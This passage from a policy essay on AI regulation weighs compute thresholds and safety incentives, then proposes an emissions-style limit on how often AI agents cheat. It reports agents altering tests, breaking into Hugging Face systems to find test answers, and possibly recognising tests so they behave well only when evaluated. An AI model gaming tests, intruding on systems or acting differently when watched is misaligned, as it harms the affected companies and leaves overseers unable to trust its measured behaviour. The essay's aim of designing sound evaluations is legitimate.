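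A compute threshold could lead developers to stay just below it, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fit under export limits. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the law's reporting duties may not apply to them. Better training methods would be enough to explain the low totals, and avoiding SB 53 would spare Anthropic little work, since it already writes most of the documents the law requires. A company that wanted to stay under the threshold might train a smaller model on the output of a very large one, because SB 53 doesn't mention computing used to generate training data. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

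These dates and documents cannot show what companies would have done without the laws. Dugoua could compare CFC substitutes with chemicals that the Montreal Protocol did not cover, but the same few laws apply to nearly all the largest Western developers. Patents are also a poor guide to training methods that companies keep secret. One possible test would compare what each company publishes about models trained with just over and just under 10^26 operations, before and after SB 53 took effect. If reports on the smaller models became less detailed while those on the larger ones did not, the law would be a likely cause.

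### Paying developers to make AI safer

Current rules penalise developers for missing documents and broken promises. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, would rather reward safer technology. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes four kinds of incentive:

- Tax credits for safety research would work like the American credit for research on drugs for rare diseases, which followed a 1983 law.
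- Customers would get a tax reduction, perhaps 10%, for using AI services with a safety certificate. Foreign developers could qualify too.
- Companies with good safety records would get priority in government purchasing. Those that invented a safety method could patent it, but would have to license it to competitors at a modest price.
- A presidential medal and a public ranking would give developers a reason to compete on safety.

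Arbel argues that rewards are easier to pass in Washington than mandates, and would fund the knowledge a later mandate would need. His account of OpenAI suggests that money is not the only obstacle to safety work. The company promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it 1 or 2%. Still, a credit might lead even a company with plenty of money to shift its next team of engineers towards safety.

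Arbel admits that safety research is hard to tell from other research, but doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to misuse a modest credit. However, a company could misuse it just by relabeling existing work. If it already spent $1 billion on research that made its models both more reliable and more capable, it could call that safety research and collect $200 million from a 20% credit without changing the research. Arbel would rely on audits to prevent this.

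His evidence for prestige is also weaker than it looks. He cites an estimate that an American quality award produced benefits about 820 times its cost, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the estimate. Firms in a government programme for safe workplaces had injury rates about half their industry average, but safer firms are more likely to join.

Arbel's main example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design. Volvo's choice shows that one company can profit from safety. But Ford had offered belts in 1956 and found they gave it no advantage, and belts became standard in every new car only after American law required them. Rewards can help produce a better device, but a mandate may still be needed to get it into products whose buyers will not pay for it.

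Certificates, like mandates, require a test of whether a model is safe. A government without such a test will have as much trouble deciding which developers to reward as which to punish.

### What a car-style standard would need

The exhaust rule combined a measured quantity with a test, a deadline that could be postponed, and a penalty. A similar rule for AI might measure how often AI agents cheat, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program it checks. Cheating can do serious damage. According to Hugging Face, the agents that broke into its systems were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

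In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A 90% cut, like the one Congress demanded for exhaust, would bring Grok 4.7's rate down to about 5%. If 5% became the limit for all models, Astra and Fable 5.2 would already comply, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would need a 92% cut. The limit would make the models with higher rates catch up, but it would not be technology-forcing in the strict sense because some existing models could meet it. A 90% cut from Astra's rate would set the limit at 0.08%, which no model in the tracker has reached. Regulators could start with 5% and later use a much lower limit to force new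 methods, much as the first exhaust limits brought in a known converter and later ones encouraged the three-way system.

The table sketches such a rule. The figures for AI are purely illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Exhaust limits of 1970 | A limit on cheating by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Grams of three pollutants per mile | Share of runs with cheating, plus a minimum share of tasks completed honestly |
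| Test | A set laboratory drive | Scenarios from a hidden and changing collection |
| Deadline | 1975 and 1976 model years | 20% after six months and 5% after 18 months |
| Escape clause | One year's delay for companies that had tried in good faith | One delay of six months, with the 20% limit still in force |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per car | No sale of a model that fails, and a fine based on revenue |

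The minimum for honest work is necessary because an agent that refuses every task never cheats. China's chatbot standard similarly limits how often a model may refuse permitted questions. A single cheating rate also counts a faked spreadsheet the same as a break-in at another company, so regulators would need separate and much lower limits for serious acts. Limiting the rate also doesn't limit the total number of incidents, which would stay the same if a company cut its agents' cheating rate by 90% while their use grew tenfold.

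The deadline could be much shorter than the five years carmakers had, because developers release new models every few months. The interim limit would give developers less reason to wait for a delay. Before granting a delay, regulators would also need evidence from someone other than the company asking for it. In 1972 catalyst makers contradicted the carmakers. Developers that already met the limit could likewise contradict a competitor that asked for more time, though they would gain if it had to stop selling its model.

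It isn't clear how the laggards would comply. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether Astra scores well because of a training method that others could adopt or because it recognises when it is being tested. If there is such a method, Arbel's patent proposal could help by paying the inventor while letting competitors use it. If Astra scores well because it recognises tests, the 5% limit would be much harder to meet than the tracker suggests.

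### A test that developers cannot rehearse

A developer that knows the test scenarios in advance can train its model on them. Suppose an agent's work includes 1,000 kinds of situation, and it cheats half the time in each. If the developer removed cheating from the 25 situations in the test, the agent's cheating rate on the test would fall from 50% to zero, but it would still cheat in about 49% of its work. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see.

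A model could also learn to tell tests from ordinary work and behave well only in tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this, but an AI model could develop the same behavior without anyone planning it if its training rewarded honesty mainly in situations that looked like tests.

An independent examiner could make it harder for companies to train models just to pass the test by keeping a large collection of scenarios secret, drawing some at random for each test and replacing them with new ones afterwards. The examiner would publish the definition of cheating and some old scenarios, so that companies knew what the law required without knowing the questions. It could also compare results on published and hidden scenarios. A model that cheated in 2% of the published scenarios and 30% of the hidden ones would probably have learned the published test instead of learning not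 to cheat.

Test questions are difficult to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the company can record every question. The examiner could run the model on its own machines, or buy access through ordinary customer accounts so that the company would not know which sessions were tests. The examiner would also have to keep the test answers away from the agents, which have already broken into one website to find answers.

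Changing the scenarios makes scores harder to compare over time, because the new ones may be easier. Examiners could run the same old model on each set as a reference. If that model cheated in 40% of last year's scenarios and 50% of this year's, the new ones probably prompt more cheating, and they could adjust other models' results accordingly.

Checking a very low limit also requires a very large test. If an agent completes 59 independent runs without cheating, an examiner can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.08% would take about 3,750 such runs. Repeating 25 scenarios 150 times each would not be enough, because runs of the same scenario tend to go the same way. The examiner would need many more scenarios, and even those might not resemble what customers ask for. Measurements of real work, like the road tests that exposed the diesel cars,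 would help if customers let auditors check a sample of their sessions.

New York could start collecting such measurements without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the office could ask large developers to publish how often their models cheat on a common test. Regulators would then know what rates different companies can achieve before setting a limit, unless Congress preempts the state's law first.
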